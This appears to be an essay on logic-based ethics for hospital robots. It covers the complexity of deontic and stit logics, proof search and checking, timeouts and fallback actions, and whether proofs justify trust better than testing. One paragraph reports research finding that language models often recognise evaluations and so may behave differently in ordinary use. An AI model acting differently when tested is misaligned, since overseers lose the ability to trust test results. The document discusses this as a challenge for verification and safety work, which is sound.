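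Planning is the largest gap. The adjudicator judges one proposed act on one occasion. A ward robot planning its evening round has to choose among many sequences of visits, and an early delay may make a later duty impossible to fulfil. Showing that each visit is permitted on its own would not show that the whole round gets every patient her medication on time.

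## The objection that proofs take too long

A ward robot that plans an evening of visits, among people who sometimes break rules, needs a logic that covers time, action, belief and obligation. Each addition tends to make proofs harder to find, and a patient may be in pain while the theorem prover searches.

Bringsjord and colleagues raised this difficulty themselves in 2006, writing of a "legendarily strong tension" between expressiveness and efficiency. They traced the classic statement of it to a 1985 article by the computer scientists Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman, who argued that the more people can say in a language, the longer it usually takes to reason in it. For example, if a table lists the drug each patient is allergic to, a program can answer a question about the patient in bed 4 by looking up one entry. But a doctor may know only that the patient is allergic to morphine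 or to codeine, which the table can't record. A logic can express this, but a program then has to work through both possibilities, and through four combinations if another patient's record has the same gap.

### What each logic costs

Computer scientists measure the time needed to answer a question by how the number of steps grows as the question gets longer. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) introduces the idea with a salad bar. A diner who takes every ingredient that tastes good by itself looks at each one once, so 1,000 ingredients take 1,000 looks. But some good ingredients taste awful together, so a diner who wants the best possible salad has to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow about a billion salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take 34 years.

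Speed helps less than one might expect. At a billion salads per second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke's text gives 37 billion years for the last case, which is a slip, because ten more ingredients multiply the time by only 1,024.)

Theorists call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A problem is decidable if some program always stops with the right answer, however long that takes.

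Many decidable problems belong to the class NP, in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a propositional formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables, since a program can quickly check any given assignment. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would make it possible to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method, and most theorists believe that none exists.

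For a NEXPTIME-complete problem, the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve these problems.

A permission follows from a code exactly when no situation makes the code true and the permission false, so the search for a situation that makes a formula true also matters for proofs. The table shows how hard it is, in the worst case, to determine whether such a situation exists.

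| Logic | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Propositional logic | NP-complete |
| Stit logic, one agent | NP-complete |
| Stit logic, two or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Stit logic with groups, three or more agents | Undecidable |
| First-order logic | Undecidable |

Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, established the results for individual agents, in a version of stit logic without operators for time. A second agent adds so much difficulty because the agents' choices are independent. The possible outcomes form a grid, with a row for each choice open to R1 and a column for each choice open to R2, and no cell may be empty. A short formula can require a grid with exponentially many cells. Horty's deontic logic adds an operator for "ought" to stit logic, so it is at least as hard.

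A logic needs an operator for groups to express that two robots together lifted a patient whom neither could lift alone. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008) proved in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* that the resulting logic is undecidable for three or more agents. They used a known result about another logic, whose formulas describe points in three-dimensional space and whose operators concern all the points on a line parallel to one of the axes.

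To connect the two logics, suppose three robots each choose one coordinate of a point, and the three choices together determine the outcome. Once two robots have chosen, the remaining possible outcomes form a line parallel to the third robot's axis. "R1 and R2 together see to it that A" means that A is true everywhere on that line. Every formula about the space therefore translates into a formula about groups. A program that could decide the logic of groups could also decide the logic of the space, but no program can decide the logic of the space.

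Herzig and Schwarzentruber also proved that no finite list of axioms, with the usual rules of inference, yields all the theorems of group stit logic. The 2006 method encodes a logic's axioms and rules, so programmers could not encode this logic completely in the ordinary way.

Small changes to a logical language can make its decision problem much harder. In *STIT is dangerously undecidable*, Schwarzentruber and Semmling studied a restricted language for what groups do and what they can do. If the language allows negation only of statements about what a group does, or only of statements about what it can do, the decision problem is NP-complete for any fixed number of agents. If it allows both, the problem becomes undecidable once there are enough agents.

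The remedy in *Fixing Group STIT* (Khaitovich, 2023) is to allow statements about only some groups of agents, which would suit a hospital. Khaitovich notes that not every set of agents counts as a collective anyway. If the overseers name few enough teams, the logic becomes decidable again.

All these results concern the worst case. Some questions are very hard or impossible to settle, but those that come up on a ward may be much easier. Furbach and colleagues, for example, quickly got an answer about the two robots in intensive care, although they used SDL, a simpler logic.

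Other approaches to machine ethics have the same problem. Stenseke examined ethics based on consequences, duties and virtues, and found intractable problems in all three, including predicting the results of combined actions, inferring causes from probabilities and learning from examples. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Anyone who rejects logic as too slow therefore has to compare it with what the alternatives can compute in the time available. In Stenseke's example of a self-driving ambulance, an approximate answer may well be better than none. But Bringsjord and colleagues ask the robot only to prove that the action it proposes is permitted, not to find the best one.

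### Finding a proof and checking one

Suppose 40 yes-or-no facts determine whether a robot may give a dose. They allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a program that tested a million per second would need almost 13 days to test them all. But if someone gives the robot a ten-line proof that the dose is permitted, a checker only has to compare each line with the rule that is supposed to justify it, which takes ten steps.

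Good provers rule out many of the combinations at once instead of testing them one at a time. A single fact on file, such as a clear allergy test, eliminates half of them, and a prover can often eliminate most of the rest in similar ways, though this is not guaranteed.

The time needed to check a proof depends on its length, and some proofs are very long. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the technique behind many theorem provers, needs exponentially many steps, as the number of pigeons grows, to show that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. The same problem could arise on a ward if a prover had to show that six robots, each with time for one injection, can't treat seven patients who all need one at six o'clock. A logic with counting allows a short proof, so a more expressive language sometimes saves time. The tension Levesque and Brachman described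 between expressiveness and speed is therefore a general tendency with exceptions.

Finding a proof and checking it are separate tasks, so a large computer elsewhere in the hospital can search for the proof while the robot carries a small program that checks it. An error in a fast, complicated prover then need not lead to a wrong permission, provided the checker is correct.

Searches that fail are often the slowest. In first-order logic, a systematic search eventually finds a proof if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't. A badly designed program can also run forever in a decidable logic. Lyon and van Berkel give the example of the formula "either agent 1 can see to it that p, or agent 2 can see to it that q", in a logic where each agent has at most two choices. The formula is not a theorem, so the program should find a situation in which it is false. But each situation the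 program constructs requires another, so the search never ends.

Their algorithm compares each new situation with the earlier ones and stops extending a branch when it starts to repeat. They prove that the algorithm always terminates, but it may still finish too late to help the patient. They concede that logical methods may not be the best choice when a machine has to decide fast.

### Four million formulas

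Bringsjord and colleagues answered the objection about speed by arguing that ethical codes are small. They estimated that a robot's code, its general truths and the facts about its domain would together come to "no more than four million formulas", and said that the machines of 2006 could already reason over that many formulas fast enough. They also expected further progress, citing an annual competition for theorem provers and research on robots that use logic to perceive and act in real time.

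They gave no calculation for the estimate, and the number of formulas is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to find. On a ward with 30 patients and 200 drugs, a rule about every patient and every drug has 6,000 instances. To decide about morphine for the patient in bed 4, a prover needs only one of them, which a good index can find almost immediately. Yet the formula that sends a carelessly written program into an endless search fits on one line. The estimate is a reasonable answer to the worry that a hospital involves too many facts, but not to the worry that proofs in an expressive logic may require too much search. Bringsjord and colleagues accepted that proofs in the mixed logics they were considering would be difficult to find in good time, "even on a case-by-case basis".

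### Simpler rules

Overseers can also give up some expressiveness for speed. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) studies a restricted pattern for the rules that ethicists, lawyers and other professionals write for robots, called SLEEC rules after the five adjectives. In one example, roughly paraphrased, a nursing home robot should open the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, it should leave them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

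To translate such rules, Troquard and colleagues turn "A, unless B, in which case C" into (¬B → A) ∧ (B → C). Let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. Let o stand for an obligation to open the curtains, n for an obligation not to open them, and s for an obligation to explain. The rule becomes:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o).

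This is ordinary propositional logic, but it can be hard to determine whether an obligation follows from a set of such rules. Troquard and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete. This means that a "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check, and that a polynomial-time method for the problem would give one for every problem in NP. Their proof uses the pattern to express "x or y or z" as "if not x, then z, unless y, in which case nothing is required". Some of the hardest problems in propositional logic consist entirely of such statements. Reasoning takes only polynomial time under what they call drastic restrictions, for instance if every condition is a negated letter and every obligation is an unnegated letter.

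A robot will usually have an easier task than this result suggests. If it has sensed every fact that the rules' conditions depend on, and each rule leads directly to a plain list of obligations, it only has to follow each rule to the branch that applies. Hard cases arise when facts are missing or the rules interact in complicated ways.

Troquard and colleagues also ran the curtain rule in two logic programming systems, which treat a statement as false if they cannot derive it. If no sensor has recorded whether the user is dressed, these systems treat the user as undressed. The robot then gets an answer where ordinary logic might give none, and the likely mistake is leaving the curtains closed. It would be far more dangerous to assume that a patient has no allergy because no test is recorded.

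The simplicity can also hide conflicts between rules. The program treats o and n as unrelated letters, so no contradiction arises if one rule requires the robot to open the curtains and another requires it not to. A programmer has to add ¬(o ∧ n) to produce the contradiction, whereas in SDL, axiom A3 does this for every obligation.

### Proofs before the robot starts work

Overseers can do much of the proof search before the robot reaches the bedside. For example, they might prove a general theorem that a robot may give any patient any drug if a doctor has prescribed it, an allergy test is clear and the patient has had no dose in the last four hours. The prover can run overnight to find this proof. At the bedside, the robot looks up three records and applies the theorem in a few steps.

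If a decision depends on only ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible situations, and a computer can work out the answer for each beforehand and store it in a table. With 40 facts, the table would have over a trillion entries, so the overseers would need general theorems.

Engineers can also examine a model of the robot itself. Lyon and van Berkel describe a 2021 program by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas that checks whether a given obligation holds in a given model. The program uses a variant of Horty's logic that also covers time. Checking one model is a different task from proving that an obligation follows in every possible model, and the result applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate.

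Proofs done in advance cover only the situations that somebody has already described. If the overseers change a rule, they have to check which theorems still follow. However, doing the proofs in advance removes the time pressure from ordinary cases, which make up most of a drug round, so it is a stronger reply to the objection than the estimate of four million formulas.

### The doctrine of double effect, timed

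Measurements on real ethical principles are scarce, but two of the researchers behind this programme, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, published some in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). They tested whether a program could apply the doctrine to two standard puzzles. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot get out of its way. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing someone in front of it, killing that person.

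Their program simulates each case with and without the action. Each death counts as −1, and the action must improve the balance by more than 0.5. Both actions reduce two deaths to one, so both pass. The program then checks the doctrine's conditions on prohibition and intention.

The last test is whether the harm is a means to the good result. The program removes every formula that mentions the person who would die and checks whether the other two still survive. If nobody is on the second track, switching the trolley still saves them, so the death there is a side effect. In the pushing case, nothing stops the trolley once that person is removed, so the death is a means. The program therefore permits switching and rejects pushing.

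| Task | Switching (seconds) | Pushing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 | 0.602 |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 | 0.801 |
| Test of whether the harm is a means | 0.49 | 0.055 |

The checks on prohibition and intention took another 0.57 seconds for both puzzles together, bringing the total to about 4.2 seconds. This would hardly delay a drug round. But the three tasks in the table took 2.2 seconds for the switching puzzle alone, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 30 metres in that time.

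A newer computer would be faster, but these puzzles involved only 39 and 38 formulas. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also supplied the obligation to save the two people as a premise, and their formalisation cannot handle uncertainty. They left out one condition of the doctrine, that the agent would prefer not to be in a situation where it has to act, because reasoning about an agent's preferences in other circumstances is computationally hard. The times are therefore evidence that a program can quickly apply a simplified version of a demanding principle to a small, fully described case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect efficiency problems in larger cases because their logic includes first-order logic. One remedy they suggest is a library of common proof patterns.

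Much of the speed came from the design of their theorem prover, ShadowProver. A prover must handle ethical principles that refer to beliefs and intentions carefully. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that Moe is the killer. A prover that treats "knows" as an ordinary relation will replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the agent does know that Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction.

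In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) describe two simple ways to use a first-order prover for such a logic. The first treats "knows" as an ordinary relation, which is fast but leads to contradictions of this kind. The second encodes all the rules of the richer logic as first-order formulas, which is accurate but can be slow.

ShadowProver instead replaces each statement about knowledge or belief with a single new letter before it calls the first-order prover, so the prover cannot substitute anything inside the statement. If the first-order prover finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the rules for knowledge and belief, adds the results to the premises and tries again. As of 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues had not yet proved that their algorithm was sound and complete, and they had no similar system to compare it with.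 A separate checker could catch unsound proofs, but it could not supply proofs that ShadowProver had missed.

### What learned provers change

In mathematics, learned systems have greatly reduced the effort of finding proofs. A neural network suggests steps or whole proofs, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks them and rejects any that contain an error. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in this way, after people had translated the problems into Lean's language. Some of the proofs took up to three days, whereas the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. By 2026 learned systems were also proving new results in research mathematics.

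These successes make it less plausible that proof search is generally too hard for machines, but they are only indirect evidence about ethical codes. Competition problems usually have few premises and need an ingenious argument, while a question about a dose may involve thousands of records but need only a short, routine proof. The main task for such questions is to select the relevant premises. A network can learn to do that too, but on many wards an ordinary index would be enough.

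Learned provers do not change the complexity results. They may find a proof much sooner in typical cases, but nobody can guarantee that they will find it before a deadline. If a learned prover has found no proof after a minute, one may still exist. To show that there is none, the robot still needs a model finder or an algorithm like Lyon and van Berkel's. Learned provers are therefore more useful for theorems that overseers prove in advance than for decisions a robot has to make within a second.

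### When no proof arrives in time

A robot whose proof search runs out of time has not established whether its action is permitted. If the search instead finds a countermodel, the countermodel shows why there is no proof. Lyon and van Berkel give the example of Yara, who has promised to return a hammer before noon and wonders whether she is obliged to walk. Their program returns a situation in which she keeps her promise without walking, perhaps by taking the bus. A nurse could use a countermodel like this to find a missing record or a gap in the code, but a timeout would not help with either.

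Stopping to consult people, as the 2006 method requires, is safe for a robot that delivers clean sheets, unless it blocks a doorway. In intensive care, waiting can break the code. If R2 holds back H2's pain medication while its prover searches for a proof, H2 suffers just as she would if R2 had delayed the medication to save money. The safeguard is based on the assumption that doing nothing needs no permission, so it lets R2 wait.

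That assumption is questionable in Horty's logic, where withholding the dose is one of the robot's choices and may be the wrong one. At least one choice is always permissible, but not necessarily withholding the dose. A safeguard that requires a proof for giving the dose but not for withholding it therefore contains an ethical judgement that the overseers may never have written into the code.

They can address this by choosing a fallback action for each kind of situation and proving in advance that the code permits it. For R2, the fallback might be to continue the current treatment and call a nurse. The robot would then search for a proof that it may do something better, and carry out the fallback if it found none before the deadline. No single fallback suits every case, since continuing the current treatment is dangerous if the patient is reacting badly to it. So the robot also needs a quick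 way to recognise which fallback applies.

Many deadlines are predictable, so the robot can often start the proof early. If medication is due at six o'clock, the prover can begin at five. If an allergy result arrives at ten to six, the robot can check whether it changes any premise used in the proof. If it doesn't, the proof is still valid and the robot doesn't need a new search.

Emergencies leave no time to wait. For a few listed actions, such as giving oxygen to a patient who has stopped breathing, overseers might reverse the usual rule and let the robot act unless it proves that the action is forbidden. If the search for a proof ran out of time, the robot would act. This would be reckless for morphine, because proving that a dose is forbidden might take longer than the deadline allowed. The overseers have to decide, for each action, whether a wrongful delay or a wrongful act would do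 more harm.

Any deadline also makes the robot's behaviour depend on its computer. Two robots with the same rules and records could treat the same patient differently because one has a slower processor. Each exception added to the rules can give the prover more to establish, so a robot may miss more deadlines after its overseers improve its rules. They therefore need to test revised rules for speed as well as consistency, on the hardware the robot will use.

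## The argument from trust: proof compared with testing

Overseers who time a robot's proofs on its own hardware are learning about the robot from trials. Bringsjord and colleagues thought trials a weak basis for trust, and their main argument for logic is that a proof provides a better one. They give the argument in a single paragraph of their 2006 article. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. If a robot could do serious harm, people need good grounds for trusting it before they put it to work.
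2. There are only two ways to get such grounds. People can run the software on test cases and observe the results (induction), or they can prove that it will behave as expected (deduction).
3. Induction can fail even if every test succeeded, because the software may still misbehave later.
4. A proof cannot fail in that way, because its conclusion is true whenever its premises are.
5. So if a robot could do serious harm, people should prefer a proof.

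The article leaves step 4 unstated, although the conclusion depends on it and critics of program verification have attacked it since the 1970s.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. A nurse who trusts a robot relies on it for something that matters, without checking it every time. Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, which is trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do. The article moves between the two, first recommending proofs as a tool for "establishing trust" and then describing software with a proof as "trustworthy".

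People don't always trust the machines that deserve it. In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino imagine a robot that solves a complicated moral problem correctly by weighing far more consequences than a person could. People who can't follow the calculation may conclude that the robot acted unethically, and so not trust it. Conversely, patients may rely on a robot that has a calm voice but often misreads labels.

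Alaieri and Vellino argue that people will trust robots only if they have repeated good experiences with them and can predict and explain the robots' decisions. If that is right, a proof will not produce trust by itself, even with an explanation in English, and nurses will also want to watch the robot do its job well for a few months.

The 2006 argument is more convincing as an argument about trustworthiness, that is, about what evidence people should demand that a robot will behave well, than as one about what will make them comfortable with the robot.

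### How good the grounds have to be

Bringsjord and colleagues write that the need for a guarantee grows with the stakes. One of their intensive care robots can end a patient's life, and they call it "manifestly imprudent" to deploy such a robot without first establishing that it will not do so.

Hardly anyone would reject this, but it does not settle how strong the evidence must be. Hospitals let doctors and nurses give morphine on the basis of examinations and supervised practice, without a formal proof that they will act correctly. Waiting for a proof can also lead to deaths if a ward has too few staff.

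High stakes are also no evidence that anyone can supply a proof. Defenders of program verification in the 1970s argued that missiles and air traffic control would justify any amount of effort. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that they believed verification was impossible however large the payoff. Their point about the payoff holds, although verification turned out to be possible.

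### What a run of successful tests shows

Bringsjord and colleagues call induction unreliable in the sense that its premises can be true and its conclusion false. This applies to every conclusion people draw from experience, including that morphine relieves pain. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, which a man feeds every day until he wrings its neck. But Paulson also points out that people expect the sun to rise for a better reason than that it always has. They have a theory of the solar system that predicts eclipses with great accuracy. Inductive evidence can be weak or very strong, so it is more useful to ask how often a tested robot is likely to fail.

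Statistics gives a partial answer. If a robot makes a mistake with probability p on each dose, independently of the others, the chance of n doses in a row without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 doses, that chance is below 5 per cent if p is greater than about one in 1,000. A run of 3,000 correct doses is therefore good evidence that the robot makes mistakes on fewer than one in 1,000 doses. Equally good evidence for a rate below one in a million would take about three million correct doses in a row, or 41 years of testing at 200 doses a day.

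This is a better argument against relying on tests alone than the general problem of induction. Testing works well for common faults but becomes impractical for the rare, disastrous ones that worried Bringsjord and colleagues.

The calculation also assumes that the robot's later work will resemble the trials. With physical machines, small differences usually have small effects. Paulson observes that an experienced driver can judge from a short drive how a car would manage a steep hill or a dirt road. A computer, he writes, is more like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that Java's standard method for sorting lists, which programmers had been using for years, was correct. The failed attempt led them to a flaw that could crash the method on certain lists of tens of millions of items.

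Learned systems are also difficult to test because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading language models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves, but testers can no longer assume that the model will behave the same way in ordinary use.

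The safeguard in the 2006 method has an advantage here because it does not depend on the robot behaving on the ward as it did in the trials. If a learned component proposes only sensible doses during testing but later proposes a dangerous one, the robot still needs a proof before it can give that dose.

### Whether anyone has reason to believe the proof

De Millo and colleagues accepted that a valid proof from true premises has a true conclusion, but they doubted that formal proofs about software would ever give anyone reason to believe anything.

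De Millo and colleagues begin with how mathematicians come to accept a theorem. Mathematicians explain the proof to colleagues, send it to referees, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other fields, and their confidence grows over the years. They rarely check a long chain of formal steps. Other mathematicians find the mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues also describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs and could not find an error in each other's work. Opinion shifted towards the American result only when a third group produced another proof of it.

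De Millo and colleagues argue that no community will examine a proof about a program. They imagine a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. The proof is long but shallow and contains no idea that anyone would want to explain to a friend, so people must accept it on faith or not at all.

This describes human readers well, but people do not have to read such a proof. A proof checker applies the same rules to line 20,000 as to line 1. The social process can instead apply to the checker, a fairly small program that many people use for thousands of different proofs. If it accepted false proofs, somebody would probably notice. The 2006 method also needs much shorter proofs than De Millo and colleagues had in mind.

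De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) considered a fully automatic verifier out of the question, and predicted that one would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) reported that Harry Lewis, who was reprinting the 1979 paper in a collection of classics, had passed on a colleague's charge of "polemical overreach". The charge fits the prediction, because researchers have since verified several real systems.

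Their warning about overconfidence has held up better. De Millo and colleagues describe a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail tend to remove its backups, so that when it does fail, it fails massively. They quote the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, who made no provision for handling certain errors because verified programs should not have any. Hospital managers could make the same mistake by dropping a nurse's second check on morphine because the robot's permissions come with proofs. There would then be nobody to catch an error in the allergy record.

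### The program on paper and the program in the machine

The philosopher James Fetzer objected for a different reason. In *Program verification* (1988) he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are physical causes of what a computer does. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, but no proof can guarantee what a physical object will do. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

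The article caused uproar. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gives a summary of the argument by three of Fetzer's critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young:

1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing how a program performs.
2. This is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but not for programs that a machine can execute.
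3. People have little to gain and much to lose from trying to guarantee what they cannot guarantee.

Fetzer accepted this summary, provided that the first statement expressed the verifiers' own view of their purpose. Many verifiers denied that it did. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, complained that he had misrepresented their goal as an absolute guarantee. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had written that people could in principle discover all the properties of a program from its text by deduction. But *Philosophy of Computer Science*, an online bibliography of the dispute, also quotes him as promising predictions "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics". With that qualification, Hoare had already conceded much of what Fetzer wanted.

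Barwise thought both sides were prone to what he called the Fallacy of Identification, confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. Verifiers prove theorems about a model of the computer. Such a theorem is informative about the real computer to the extent that the model fits it, just as a theorem about idealised planets is informative about real ones. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that the fit is very close, and that although a physical logic gate does not always behave like the corresponding mathematical function, the difference is too small for Fetzer's objection to matter. Barwise agreed that models of computers are better than most, because people build computers and understand how they work. He accepted that proofs about machines have limits, but rejected the conclusion that the effort is fruitless.

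Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, disputes the second statement. Verification compares a program with a specification, the formal statement of the property that a proof is meant to establish. If the specification is true whatever happens, such as "the program stops or it does not", a one-line proof shows that any program satisfies it, even one running on a real machine. This refutes the claim that no real program can be verified, but it also shows that a proof can guarantee very little, since a robot that satisfies such a specification may do anything at all.

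According to *When Logic Meets Engineering* (De Mol and Primiero, 2015), Bringsjord argued in a 2015 reply to Fetzer that Fetzer's position refutes itself because it depends on the same fallibility that Fetzer finds in computing. A fuller version of the argument starts from the fact that Fetzer presents his own case as a deduction. People carry out deductions with their brains, which are physical and sometimes go wrong. If physical fallibility prevents a proof from guaranteeing anything about a computer, it also prevents Fetzer's argument from guaranteeing its conclusion.

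This reply works against Fetzer's absolute language, but he could still claim that his conclusion is very probably true, which is enough for an engineer to take the warning seriously. The reply also weakens Bringsjord's own position. If everybody's deductions run on fallible hardware, nobody can claim that a proof, as people actually produce and use it, cannot fail. Step 4 of the trust argument is true of a proof as an abstract object, but not of the proofs a hospital gets from a computer.

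### How much doubt a proof leaves

Uncertain premises do not make a proof useless. The philosopher Ernest Adams showed that in a valid argument the probability that the conclusion is false is never greater than the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. Suppose a robot proves that it may give morphine to the patient in bed 4, and that these are the chances of error:

| What the permission depends on | Chance that it is wrong |
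|---|---|
| The patient is the person named in the record | 1 in 1,000 |
| The allergy result is correct | 1 in 1,000 |
| The prescription is correct | 1 in 10,000 |
| The checker and its computer worked properly | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The chance that the robot wrongly concludes that the code permits the dose is then at most 0.002101, or about two in 1,000. The figures are invented, but they show that the fallible electronics Fetzer emphasised may add almost nothing to the total. Most of the risk comes from errors in ordinary records, which a hospital can reduce by checking wristbands and repeating allergy tests.

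Nobody can make such a list for a neural network that only outputs "give the dose". Testers can measure how often it is wrong, but they cannot divide the error among premises and work on the worst one. This is a considerable advantage of proofs, even if they sometimes fail.

### The record of verified software

Researchers have now verified enough software to see where its errors occur. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code satisfy a detailed specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including research on methods. So De Millo and colleagues were wrong that nobody could produce such a proof, although few people will want to do that much work for large programs.

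Another well-known example is CompCert, a compiler that translates C into processor instructions. Its makers proved that the translation preserves what the program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues described a tool that generates random C programs, runs them through several compilers and compares the results. If two compilers disagree, at least one is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. They found errors in CompCert too, but in parts the proof did not cover. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time spent testing it, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could not find wrong-code errors.

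This result, which came from testing, is good evidence for the value of proof. De Mol and Primiero quote the view of CompCert's developers that, for everyday software, the errors a compiler adds are negligible compared with those already in the program, and that CompCert is meant for systems on which lives or critical infrastructure depend.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports 16 bugs:

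| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the system to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

Some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, which is impressive because distributed protocols are very hard to get right. However, a server crash still matters to users when the fault is in the connecting code.

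Looking back in 2025, Paulson concludes that people do not seem to discover bugs in verified code. The evidence supports him, though verified systems are mostly small and written with great care by experts, which may explain part of their reliability. The specification errors in Fonseca's study also count against the guarantee, even though they were not errors in the code. Overall, though, the proofs did what they were supposed to do, and the problems arose in what they relied on, such as the specifications.

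On a hospital ward, the corresponding edges are the program that turns a sensor reading into "no allergy", the program that turns a permitted dose into a syringe movement, and the ethical code itself.

### Proving the wrong thing

De Millo and colleagues pointed out that people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so there must be an informal step between them. They were distressed to learn that anyone disputed this. No proof can cover that step, because proving that a specification captures what people want would require a formal statement of what they want, which would be another specification.

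Real requirements are also long and peculiar. De Millo and colleagues report that the French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate rates for going uphill and downhill. A hospital's drug policy is probably just as complicated.

Wi-Fi provides a case of a correct proof with an inadequate specification. When a phone joins a protected network, the phone and the router exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that this key stays secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make the phone reinstall the key, which resets counters that the encryption depends on and can expose the traffic. The attacker never learned the key, so the attack did not contradict the proof. The proof's specification did not cover when a device should install the key.

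Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out in 1985 that a proof about a missile system may establish that it will raise the voltage on a certain line, whereas people want it to launch a missile only if an attack is real. He describes an incident in the American defence system in which an operator mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a full Soviet attack, and the computer holding the tape then came into service by chance. A proof that the computer processed its input correctly would not have protected against this mistake.

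Barwise therefore distinguishes the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole computer system. Proving a whole system correct would require a model of the computer, its surroundings and its users, including what the users believe about the program and even whether they can handle a mouse accurately. He writes that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. On a hospital ward, the users include tired nurses, some of whom will enter a dose under the wrong patient's name.

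Even a good specification can lose its value as people revise it. De Millo and colleagues observe that checking a program against a specification is informative only if people derived the two independently. But when a program fails, programmers often change the specification to fit what they have learned about the program. Overseers could do the same with an ethical code. If the robot keeps stopping because it cannot prove that its actions are permitted, staff will press the overseers to loosen the code. After enough revisions, the code may describe what the robot would have done anyway, even though all the proofs are still valid.

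### A permitted action and a well-behaved robot

The trust argument is about proving that software "will behave as expected", but the 2006 method proves only that the ethical code permits particular actions. A robot could prove that it may give the patient in bed 4 five milligrams of morphine, then give the patient in bed 5 ten milligrams without looking for a proof.

Even when a robot's actions are proved to be permitted, people need grounds for three further beliefs before they can trust it: that no command reaches the motors unless the checker has accepted a proof for it, that the motors do what the command describes, and that the premises are true. Engineers could establish the first by verification, because the program that blocks unproved commands can be small and a kernel like seL4 can prevent the rest of the robot's software from bypassing it. They would have to establish the second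 by measurement, such as weighing what the syringe delivers. The third depends on the hospital's records and on people.

This makes the trust argument weaker than it first appears, since a permission proof is only one part of the case for trusting a robot. But it also makes verification more feasible, because nobody has to verify the neural network that plans the robot's route or recognises faces if a small verified program stands between it and any dangerous action.

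### Guarantees for advanced AI

A similar argument has since become prominent in debates about much more powerful systems. Steve Omohundro (2015), in *Logic for Safety*, complained that many people misunderstood what mathematical proof could do for the safety of AI. In 2023 he and the physicist Max Tegmark called provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Both then joined David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which sets out a general framework with three parts:

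- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

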